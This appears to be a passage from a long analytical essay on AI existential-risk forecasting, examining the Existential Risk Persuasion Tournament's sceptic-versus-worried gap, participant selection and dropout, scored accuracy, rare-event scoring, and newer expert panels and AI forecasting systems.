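None of the questions came close to explaining most of the gap between the sceptics and the worried participants. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, FRI expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, so a positive finding would worry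 them, while a negative one would reassure the worried group.

There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are hard to find. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe given no)

If both people give "yes" the same probability, they should expect the gap between them, in percentage points, to be at least as large after the answer as it is now. Any narrowing after one answer is offset by widening after the other. They can expect a question to bring them closer together only if they disagree about the answer in advance, so that at least one of them is likely to be surprised.

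For example, suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that a dangerous ability appears by 2030 at 60%. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 30% if the ability appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of the ability appearing at 2%, and would barely change their estimate of catastrophe if it didn't appear. In that case, the gap between them would fall from about 20 percentage points to about five. The XPT's groups agreed about much of what AI would do in the near future, which may be why most questions about near-term progress didn't separate the two sides in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues found that AI's economic effects and many measures of its abilities were weak cruxes.

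The questions that mattered most to one group often mattered much less to the other. Worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would assume that people they trusted had seen important new evidence, though social pressure could also play a part.

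A question can be useful to one person without reducing the disagreement. At least half of each group had at least one question whose answer would give them 5–10% as much information as learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this amount with a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a piece of good news at one in five. The person's estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% after hearing the good news and rise to 29.7% otherwise.

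### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the broader set of harms over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. Besides extinction, these harms include the population halving because of misaligned AI, and average wellbeing falling below four out of ten.

The sceptics spread this risk much more evenly over the period than the worried group, who concentrated it before 2100. If the sceptics' 30% assumed a constant yearly risk, the chance of one of these harms before 2100 would be about 2.7%. Their median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, so they must have expected most early harms to be survivable, or most of the danger to come later.

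The sceptics' other answers suggest that they expected the danger to come later. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the sceptics also gave a 90% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. That leaves at least 350 years in which AI is better than humans at almost all such work but humans are still in charge. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that there would always be a long tail of tasks that required people. FRI lists the reasons for this long delay among the questions that need more research. The wording may explain some of the delay. A commenter pointed out that the question doesn't make clear whether AI would count as the main force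 if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that represented their interests.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to views that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points are different reference classes, so the study fairly directly supports the idea that the groups had different priors.

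Sceptical didn't mean unconcerned, though. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Most of the study's questions will resolve by 2030 and show which group was better at predicting AI in the near term. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100. The XPT's early results haven't given either side an advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that participants' accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

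## Who took part and who dropped out

The XPT's medians depend on who joined, who left, and how hard the rest kept working. FRI's confidence intervals for the medians don't reflect any of this. FRI calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the forecasts it had collected and measuring how much the median varied between samples. This method can't show what people who never joined would have forecast, or what those who left would have ended up believing.

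### Who joined

FRI looked for experts by contacting academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It also posted a call on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has given a lot of attention to AI risk. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified them by their publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those it judged best qualified.

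The 80 experts selected were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to the working paper, the people who signed up can't be treated as representative of experts in their fields.

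The obvious worry is that this made the experts' 3% too high. Someone who thinks AI extinction is science fiction has little reason to spend four months discussing it, and people who go to effective altruism meetups are probably more worried about AI than most AI researchers. There is a limit to how much the meetup-goers could have mattered. Removing 42% of a group can only move its median to somewhere between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the original forecasts, and it reaches the 29th only if every meetup-goer gave a higher forecast than everyone else. (The 42% is for all 80 experts, and the share among the AI specialists could be quite different.)

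But removing the meetup-goers wouldn't necessarily make the median more accurate. Some may have joined the movement because studying these risks had worried them, so leaving them out could also remove informed forecasts. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

The nuclear forecasts also count slightly against the idea that the experts were repeating the movement's usual views. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed, the nuclear experts' 0.55% for extinction by 2100 is 5.5 times the estimate that Ord, one of the movement's best-known writers, gave for the broader event of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century. But there were only 12 nuclear specialists, and few of them may have been meetup-goers. Some of the most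 worried AI researchers may also have stayed away because they were busy working on AI safety, which would have made the 3% too low.

Another commenter suggested that the important difference was personality. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but a tournament is a strange way for an expert to spend four months. The experts who said yes may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The commenter proposed giving every participant a personality test and recruiting a third group of academics who work on unrelated topics and have similar demands on their time. If that group also gave high estimates, willingness to join would be a plausible cause. FRI hasn't reported running such a study, so the idea remains a guess.

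Some participants doubted that the superforecaster and expert labels were accurate. One wrote afterwards that FRI seemed to have counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, and another had the impression that the selection hadn't been very strict. An Astral Codex Ten post raised the possibility that some of the "AI experts" might be people who build robot arms and had never encountered the arguments about extinction. One participant complained that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. These are individual impressions, but if they are right, the gap between 0.38% and 3% is a less reliable comparison of forecasting skill with expert knowledge than it appears.

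### How many left

The commenter who proposed the personality explanation gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The underlying counts appear in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the working paper with the 2025 journal version, which carries a warning that its content is unverified. It quotes a footnote in the journal version, according to which 111 people completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts. The starting groups had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so 17 superforecasters and 41 experts left, which matches the commenter's percentages. The total, 58 of 169 or 34%, matches the working paper's figure for attrition between the initial forecasts and the end of the tournament.

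How far could this have moved the medians? Suppose an analyst has final forecasts only from the people who stayed, and wants the median for everyone who started. If a share d of the group left, and every leaver would have given a lower forecast than every stayer, the full group's median is at this percentile of the stayers' forecasts:

(0.5 − d) / (1 − d)

If everyone who dropped out would have given a higher forecast, it is at 0.5 / (1 − d). These are the worst cases in each direction.

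| Group | Started | Finished | Left | Where the full group's median could be among the stayers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% | 38th to 62nd percentile |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% | Anywhere |
| Everyone | 169 | 111 | 34% | 24th to 76th percentile |

The effect of a shift from the 38th to the 62nd percentile depends on how closely the forecasts cluster around the median. The forecasts at those two percentiles could be nearly the same, because many people round their answers, or they could be far apart. If the superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction were as spread out as the two groups' pooled forecasts, a rough interpolation gives a range of about 0.07% to 0.7% around a median of 0.38%. Even the top of that range is well below the experts' 3%, so dropout among the superforecasters probably can't explain the gap between the groups.

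This method sets no limit on the experts' median, because more than half of them dropped out. If all 41 who left had stayed and given the same forecast, such as 0% or 90%, that forecast would be the full group's median, whatever the other 39 believed.

### Using the leavers' early forecasts

Half of the experts dropped out, but according to the same footnote, FRI included data from people who left in the relevant analyses. The published counts confirm this. Hadshar's table has AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, although only 72 finished. About 30 of the 32 AI specialists are in the group behind the 3% median, so that group must include many of the experts who left, unless nearly all of them came from other fields.

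The data lack only the changes that the leavers would have made to their forecasts if they had stayed, which is a much smaller problem. If no more than four of the 41 experts who left (5% of the original 80) would have changed their forecasts appreciably, the full group's final median would be roughly between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the forecasts FRI has. If ten would have, the range widens to about the 37th to the 63rd. The narrower range seems reasonable because few of the people who stayed changed their minds much, although the leavers could have been more persuadable.

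*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people dropped out of the group that discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system, compared with three and none in the two other groups. For people who dropped out, the main analysis reused their earlier answers, as if the conversation would have had no effect on them. A stricter check, called Lee bounds, removed the most extreme answers from the groups that had lost fewer people until all the groups had kept the same share. Every effect that was significant in the main analysis kept the same direction under this check, but some of the confidence intervals reached zero.

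The first method suits the XPT well. Lee bounds are less useful for comparing its two groups because they assume random assignment, and researchers did not randomly assign people to be superforecasters or nuclear experts.

The conspiracy study also compared the people who left with those who stayed. The leavers trusted AI slightly more but were otherwise similar. The equivalent for the XPT would be to compare the first-stage forecasts of those who left and those who stayed. If the experts who left had started at a median of 1% and those who stayed at 5%, for example, a median of the finishers alone would be badly misleading. *Deep Analysis* found no formal analysis of attrition bias in the journal version. Other researchers may be able to do one, because *xpt-lib*, the public code and data behind FRI's report, includes anonymised IDs for the superforecasters and experts, and each expert's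 specialty.

The evidence on why people left is so far only anecdotal. One participant, who completed the first stage and later asked to withdraw, said it was tedious to reword the same general scepticism for dozens of slightly different questions. He thought the questions pushed people towards taking extinction seriously, and compared the tournament to a push poll, a survey designed to influence its respondents. If many sceptics left for these reasons, the people who finished would have been more worried on average than those who started. But by his own account he was neither an academic nor a superforecaster, and most of the experts who left may have run out of time.

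### The outside evaluations

Two reviewers evaluated the working paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research outside the usual journal system (*Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2024; *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluation summary includes questions about whether FRI adequately considered attrition bias and chose its experts reasonably. It also includes concerns about participants' lack of training, the possibility that seeing earlier forecasts anchored their answers, and confidence intervals that don't properly capture the uncertainty.

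The complaint about the intervals is a good one, because they don't account for selection or dropout. It is harder to act on the complaint about experts, because there is no agreed list of experts on AI extinction from which to draw a better sample.

According to the summary, the authors hadn't provided a written response. The journal version, published the following year, had less about dropout than the earlier version. *Deep Analysis* suggests that this was probably to save space and that the paper was almost certainly already under review at the journal when the evaluations appeared, so we can't infer much from the revisions about what the authors thought of the criticisms.

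### Other expert panels

The project lost a third of its participants over four months, which isn't obviously bad given that, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), it typically took people dozens of hours. The conspiracy study lost under 5% of its 766 participants, but it required far less of them.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 17%, so the worst-case calculation gives no limit for it either, and there are no early answers from the other 83% to fall back on. A reader of the XPT results thought that researchers worried about AI were probably more likely to answer such surveys, which would make the surveys' medians too high. AI Impacts does know how many people it invited, whereas FRI advertised openly, so nobody can say how many experts saw the XPT and ignored it. The XPT's 66% completion rate therefore isn't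 comparable to the survey's 17% response rate, and it doesn't show that the XPT's experts were more representative.

### Fading effort

People can stay in a tournament but stop working on it. One participant found a note showing that he had spent around 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. At that rate, his 15 assigned questions would have taken more than 22 hours before any discussion began. He gradually lost motivation, and found most other people's notes hard to read because they had written them in a hurry. McCluskey felt that the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months and that most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks.

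Superforecasters and experts first worked in separate teams, and FRI merged the teams only later. One participant recalled that by then they had been forecasting for months, and that FRI no longer required them to post in the forum, as it had in the first team stage. Another said that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. A third remembered forecasters giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one forecaster predicting that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. But one participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

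A few careless answers have little effect on a median. If 10% of a group answered carelessly, removing them would leave the median between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the original forecasts. Copying could distort the median more, because it can move many forecasts in the same direction. A biology expert admitted going along with everyone else's predictions on AI (these wouldn't have affected the AI experts' 3%). Another participant guessed that about an eighth of his group had taken Carlsmith's list of premises and filled in their own numbers. One who put the probability of AI extinction at 22% suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it. Such copying could make a group's forecasts look more independent than they are and push the median up or down, depending on whom people copied.

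Morris and FRI say they learned practical lessons about keeping busy professionals involved in "a demanding multi-month marathon", and they hope to build a panel of forecasters that works together over several years. It isn't clear how to make people care more. The participant with the 90-minute forecast wanted teams of three to five, where he might have got to know people. Karger and colleagues lean towards more anonymity, at least in people's judgments, because people can more easily abandon a position nobody knows they held. Small teams whose members submit their forecasts privately might meet both aims.

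More effort would probably not have led the two groups to agree. The participant who blamed fading effort for the lack of agreement later added that he thought other causes mattered more, and the more intensive discussions in the 2023 study also produced little agreement.

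## What the scored forecasts show

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the XPT's forecasts against real events for the first time, using the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. These covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI wanted to know whether superforecasters or domain experts had been more accurate, and whether the most accurate forecasters held different views about existential risk from the rest.

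### Superforecasters and experts tied

FRI scored domain experts on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles if the scores follow a bell curve. This difference wasn't statistically significant.

Despite the tie, the scores may contain some signal. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Part of that gap could reflect effort, because XPT participants had months to research and discuss their answers.

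However, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would also be right on every question about human extinction until extinction happened, so its good record here is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

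Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The gain in accuracy is a good reason to quote a group's median, such as 0.38% or 3%, instead of any one member's estimate. But a median only cancels out errors in different directions, and most of the errors on AI were in the same direction.

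### AI progress was too fast and clean energy too slow

Three of the AI questions were about how well systems would do on standard benchmark tests of ability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

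| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated progress all four times, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four outcomes clearly weren't independent, since an unexpectedly fast improvement in language models would raise all four results. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of near-term AI progress. At the other extreme, if they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four.

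On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

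In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about clean energy. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't. Alternatively, people who study a technology may tend to be optimistic about how quickly it will advance, and AI happened to advance quickly. Two technologies aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

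This pattern also helps explain how the groups could tie overall despite the gap on AI. The overall comparison pools AI experts, who did better than the superforecasters on the benchmarks, with climate experts, who did worse on at least these two questions. The AI outcomes are also a small part of the total. As a rough illustration, if we treat the four as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier scores were better by an average of 0.24. Averaged over 38 questions, that advantage shrinks to 0.025, which a few bad misses elsewhere could cancel. On questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, almost everyone scored well.

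The four AI outcomes are more relevant than the overall tie to deciding whom to trust about AI. They support trusting the experts more on how fast AI will improve over the next few years, but extending that trust to their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe requires a further inference.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that does not by itself show that 0.38% is too low. In the climate results, forecasters were too optimistic about clean technology, and the same reasoning would imply that they underestimated the risk from climate change. Maybe they did, but a $3 error in forecasting the price of hydrogen is hardly evidence about the chance of climate change killing a tenth of humanity.

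To see whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried than the rest, FRI divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a score based on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is roughly

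true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

where a reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no luck. If the reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. With 150 participants, the margin of error would be about 0.16, so researchers could easily miss it. A strong link would probably have been visible. The scores also cover every subject, so they don't show whether people who were right about AI in particular had different views on AI risk.

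FRI's survey after the XPT bears on how much forecasters should change their risk estimates after correcting their views of AI progress. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose about fourfold, to 1%, which was still below the 2% that the experts gave without assuming AGI.

FRI has more recent estimates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that it started in June 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, with the same threshold as in the XPT. Participants answered once on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical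 tasks. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Someone who accepts the figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If the surprises on MATH and the olympiad persuade them to double the chance of rapid progress to 40%, their estimate rises by less than half, to 5.2%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% under slow progress and 0.5% under rapid progress would raise their estimate by the same proportion, from 0.18% to 0.26%.

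Benchmark results also affect people's timelines less directly than this example implies. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The group didn't consider this obvious, since someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. They might think that passing tests is much easier than running a company or a power station. To them, a higher score on MATH is only weak evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive.

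The surprises are a good reason to raise a low estimate somewhat, especially one that depended on AI arriving late. They probably can't justify raising it from 0.38% to 3%, because that also requires a different view of what happens after advanced AI arrives, which none of the resolved questions tested.

### How many questions a small probability needs

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.38% to every event in a set, another gives 3%, and none of the events happens. Each such question favours the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027. The number of independent questions needed to reach a ratio of 20 is

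n = ln 20 / ln[(1 − lower forecast) / (1 − higher forecast)]

which is about 113. A ratio of 20 would turn even odds between the two forecasters into a probability of about 95% that the lower one is right. The table includes two other pairs of forecasts for comparison.

| Forecasts compared | Questions needed if nothing happens | Chance of no events if the lower forecast is right | Chance if the higher forecast is right |
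| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 10% | 32 | 72% | 3.4% |
| 0.38% and 3% | 113 | 65% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | About 3,300 | 72% | 3.6% |

If the two groups had given probabilities of 0.38% and 3% to the event in each of the 38 resolved XPT questions, and none of the events had happened, the likelihood ratio would have been only 2.8 in favor of the group with the lower forecasts. Most of the questions were not about events this unlikely.

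If one forecaster gives an event a 0.38% chance, the other gives it 3%, and it happens, that favours the higher forecast by a ratio of 7.9, enough to cancel out about 78 questions on which nothing happened. Even if 0.38% is correct every time, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one event among the 113 questions. Allowing for such events, reaching strong evidence for 0.38% would take about 160 questions on average if 0.38% is correct, and reaching equally strong evidence for 3% would take about 83 if 3% is correct.

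The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about whether different countries will use nuclear weapons in the same war provide little more evidence than one. Doing well on 113 unrelated rare events is encouraging because it shows skill with rare events in general, but it doesn't directly test a forecaster's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

The choice of scoring rule affects how visible these differences are:

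| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.992 | 0.0038 | 5.57 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.0010 | 6.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01% receive nearly the same penalty even if the event happens, with a difference of only 0.002. Under the log score, the penalties differ by 2.3, and each further tenfold reduction in the forecast adds another 2.3. The log score is therefore much better for judging tiny probabilities, though a few surprises can dominate a forecaster's average.

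Switching to the log score doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so reaching ln 20 still takes 113 or 3,300 questions. The same limit applies to newer scoring rules. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a family of proper rules for very small probabilities, such as a chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion that a language model produces a particular harmful output. Ordinary sampling would take far too long at these rates, so the method splits the rare output into more common steps and estimates each step by running the model many times. The chance of an AI catastrophe this century can't be estimated this way, because the century happens only once.

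The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes such estimates as speculation presented as quantification. The numbers above support part of this criticism, since no existing track record can show that someone can reliably tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk. They don't show that people can't make such distinctions. In an account published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman described research in which forecasters gained the most from precision when the probabilities were very small. He said the difference between 5% and 2%, for example, could matter for policy. But those forecasts concerned events that researchers could later check, and 2% is still about five times the superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction.

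### What the newer panel adds

LEAP provides a larger and more recent record than the XPT, at least for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run it for three years, regularly surveying experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute says the experts include 76 computer scientists, 41 of them professors, and another 76 people from the AI industry.

Early forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel seem to repeat the XPT's underestimates. In late 2025, FRI asked panelists to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which already exceeds the 2026 forecast and matches the 2030 forecast about five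 years early.

A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look less dramatic. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved one, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added two to the combined total. Epoch AI raises a similar issue about a benchmark on which progress in 2025 fell short of forecasts. Counting every problem that any model had ever solved gives 87%, and Epoch AI doesn't think the forecasters as a group should change their views much because of that miss.

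In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey began, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, this result exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two groups' forecasts were only about 10% to 13% above it.

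On average, panelists have raised their expectations of AI's impact, and superforecasters have raised theirs more than experts have. FRI asks them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them, though 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

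The superforecasters' timelines are now slightly shorter than the experts'. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Under FRI's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

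These changes allow a better test of whether slow timelines caused the superforecasters' low risk estimates. If they did, those estimates should now be close to the experts'. FRI's summary of the May and June survey gives the catastrophe medians only for experts, so it doesn't allow that comparison. It does include forecasts from superforecasters, experts and the public for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave this 70%, the experts 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters therefore think serious harm from AI is likely, but they could still think an event that kills 800 million people is very unlikely.

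The LEAP experts' catastrophe forecasts are surprisingly low compared with those of the XPT's AI experts, who in 2022 gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress. The LEAP experts' median was 2% assuming slow progress by 2030, and only 10% even assuming rapid progress. If the risk under moderate progress lies between these figures, a consistent forecaster with these views would give an overall estimate between 2% and 10%. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% is just inside this range, and the XPT experts' 12% is above it.

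The most likely reason is that FRI recruited different people. LEAP's professors and industry staff may have fewer links to effective altruism than the XPT's experts did. LEAP's participants also answer surveys, whereas the XPT's debated in teams. Either way, the difference suggests that expert estimates depend a lot on which experts researchers ask, so the XPT's 12% and 3% may be higher than a broader group would have given.

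Combining the conditional forecasts into one overall number requires the probability of each scenario, and FRI made a mistake when it first reported those probabilities. It had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of progress at the end of 2030, but it presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the two are different. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. According to updates in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised both the report and the post.

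The next survey, which ran until 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and produced no new risk estimates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 in 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. LEAP's panelists therefore think rapid progress would make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

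### Can automated forecasters do better?

No human panel will carefully answer 3,300 questions about rare events, but an AI system could. Several systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms and from data series such as share prices and conflict records. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. FRI's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity in November 2026 from a trend line.

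FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for the difficulty of questions that the two sides didn't share. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these criticisms are fair.

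*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) provides independent evidence for the concern about market prices. It examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it after a correction for multiple testing. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it won't help with AI extinction, because a price means very little when nobody could collect on a winning bet.

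Metaculus' results are less vulnerable to the complaint about old human forecasts, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in its live tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the professionals' lead over the AI team at only 1.25 points per question in early 2026, which isn't statistically significant. On Metaculus' logarithmic scale, a lead of that size means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as showing that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true until mid-2025, when a team of ten professionals was ahead by 20 points per question.

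These headline results are averages over ordinary questions, so they don't show how accurate the systems are when forecasting probabilities below 1%. A third of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved as yes, so it is poorly suited to testing forecasts of one-in-a-thousand events. For questions with numerical answers, Metaculus also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the expected range. This avoids enormous penalties, but it also means that the AI systems' very worst forecasts can go unpenalized.

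A larger set of questions doesn't necessarily reveal errors about rare events. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested AI systems on 1,417 questions from late 2025, using a fixed collection of web pages so that the systems couldn't look up the answers. The set was large enough to detect differences of 0.004 in the average Brier score. But suppose 100 of the questions concerned events with a true probability of 3%, and a system said 0.38% for all of them. Its expected average score would be about 0.00005 worse than if it had said 3%, roughly an eightieth of the smallest detectable difference. A system could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight about rare events and still rank first.

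Good calibration across a whole set of questions doesn't rule this out either. The best-calibrated of the four standard systems in that study was also the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who gives London's average chance of rain every day without looking at a radar. Similarly, a system could give every rare event the correct average probability without being able to tell which ones were more likely.

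Human experts who reviewed the worst forecasts of the study's most accurate standard system found that one of its errors was relying too strictly on base rates after the process that produced them had broken down, a weakness that matters for unprecedented events. In a more accurate system that combined several methods, considering how its own forecast might be wrong was among the three most prominent features of the reasoning on 38% of questions, compared with 4% to 10% for the standard systems.

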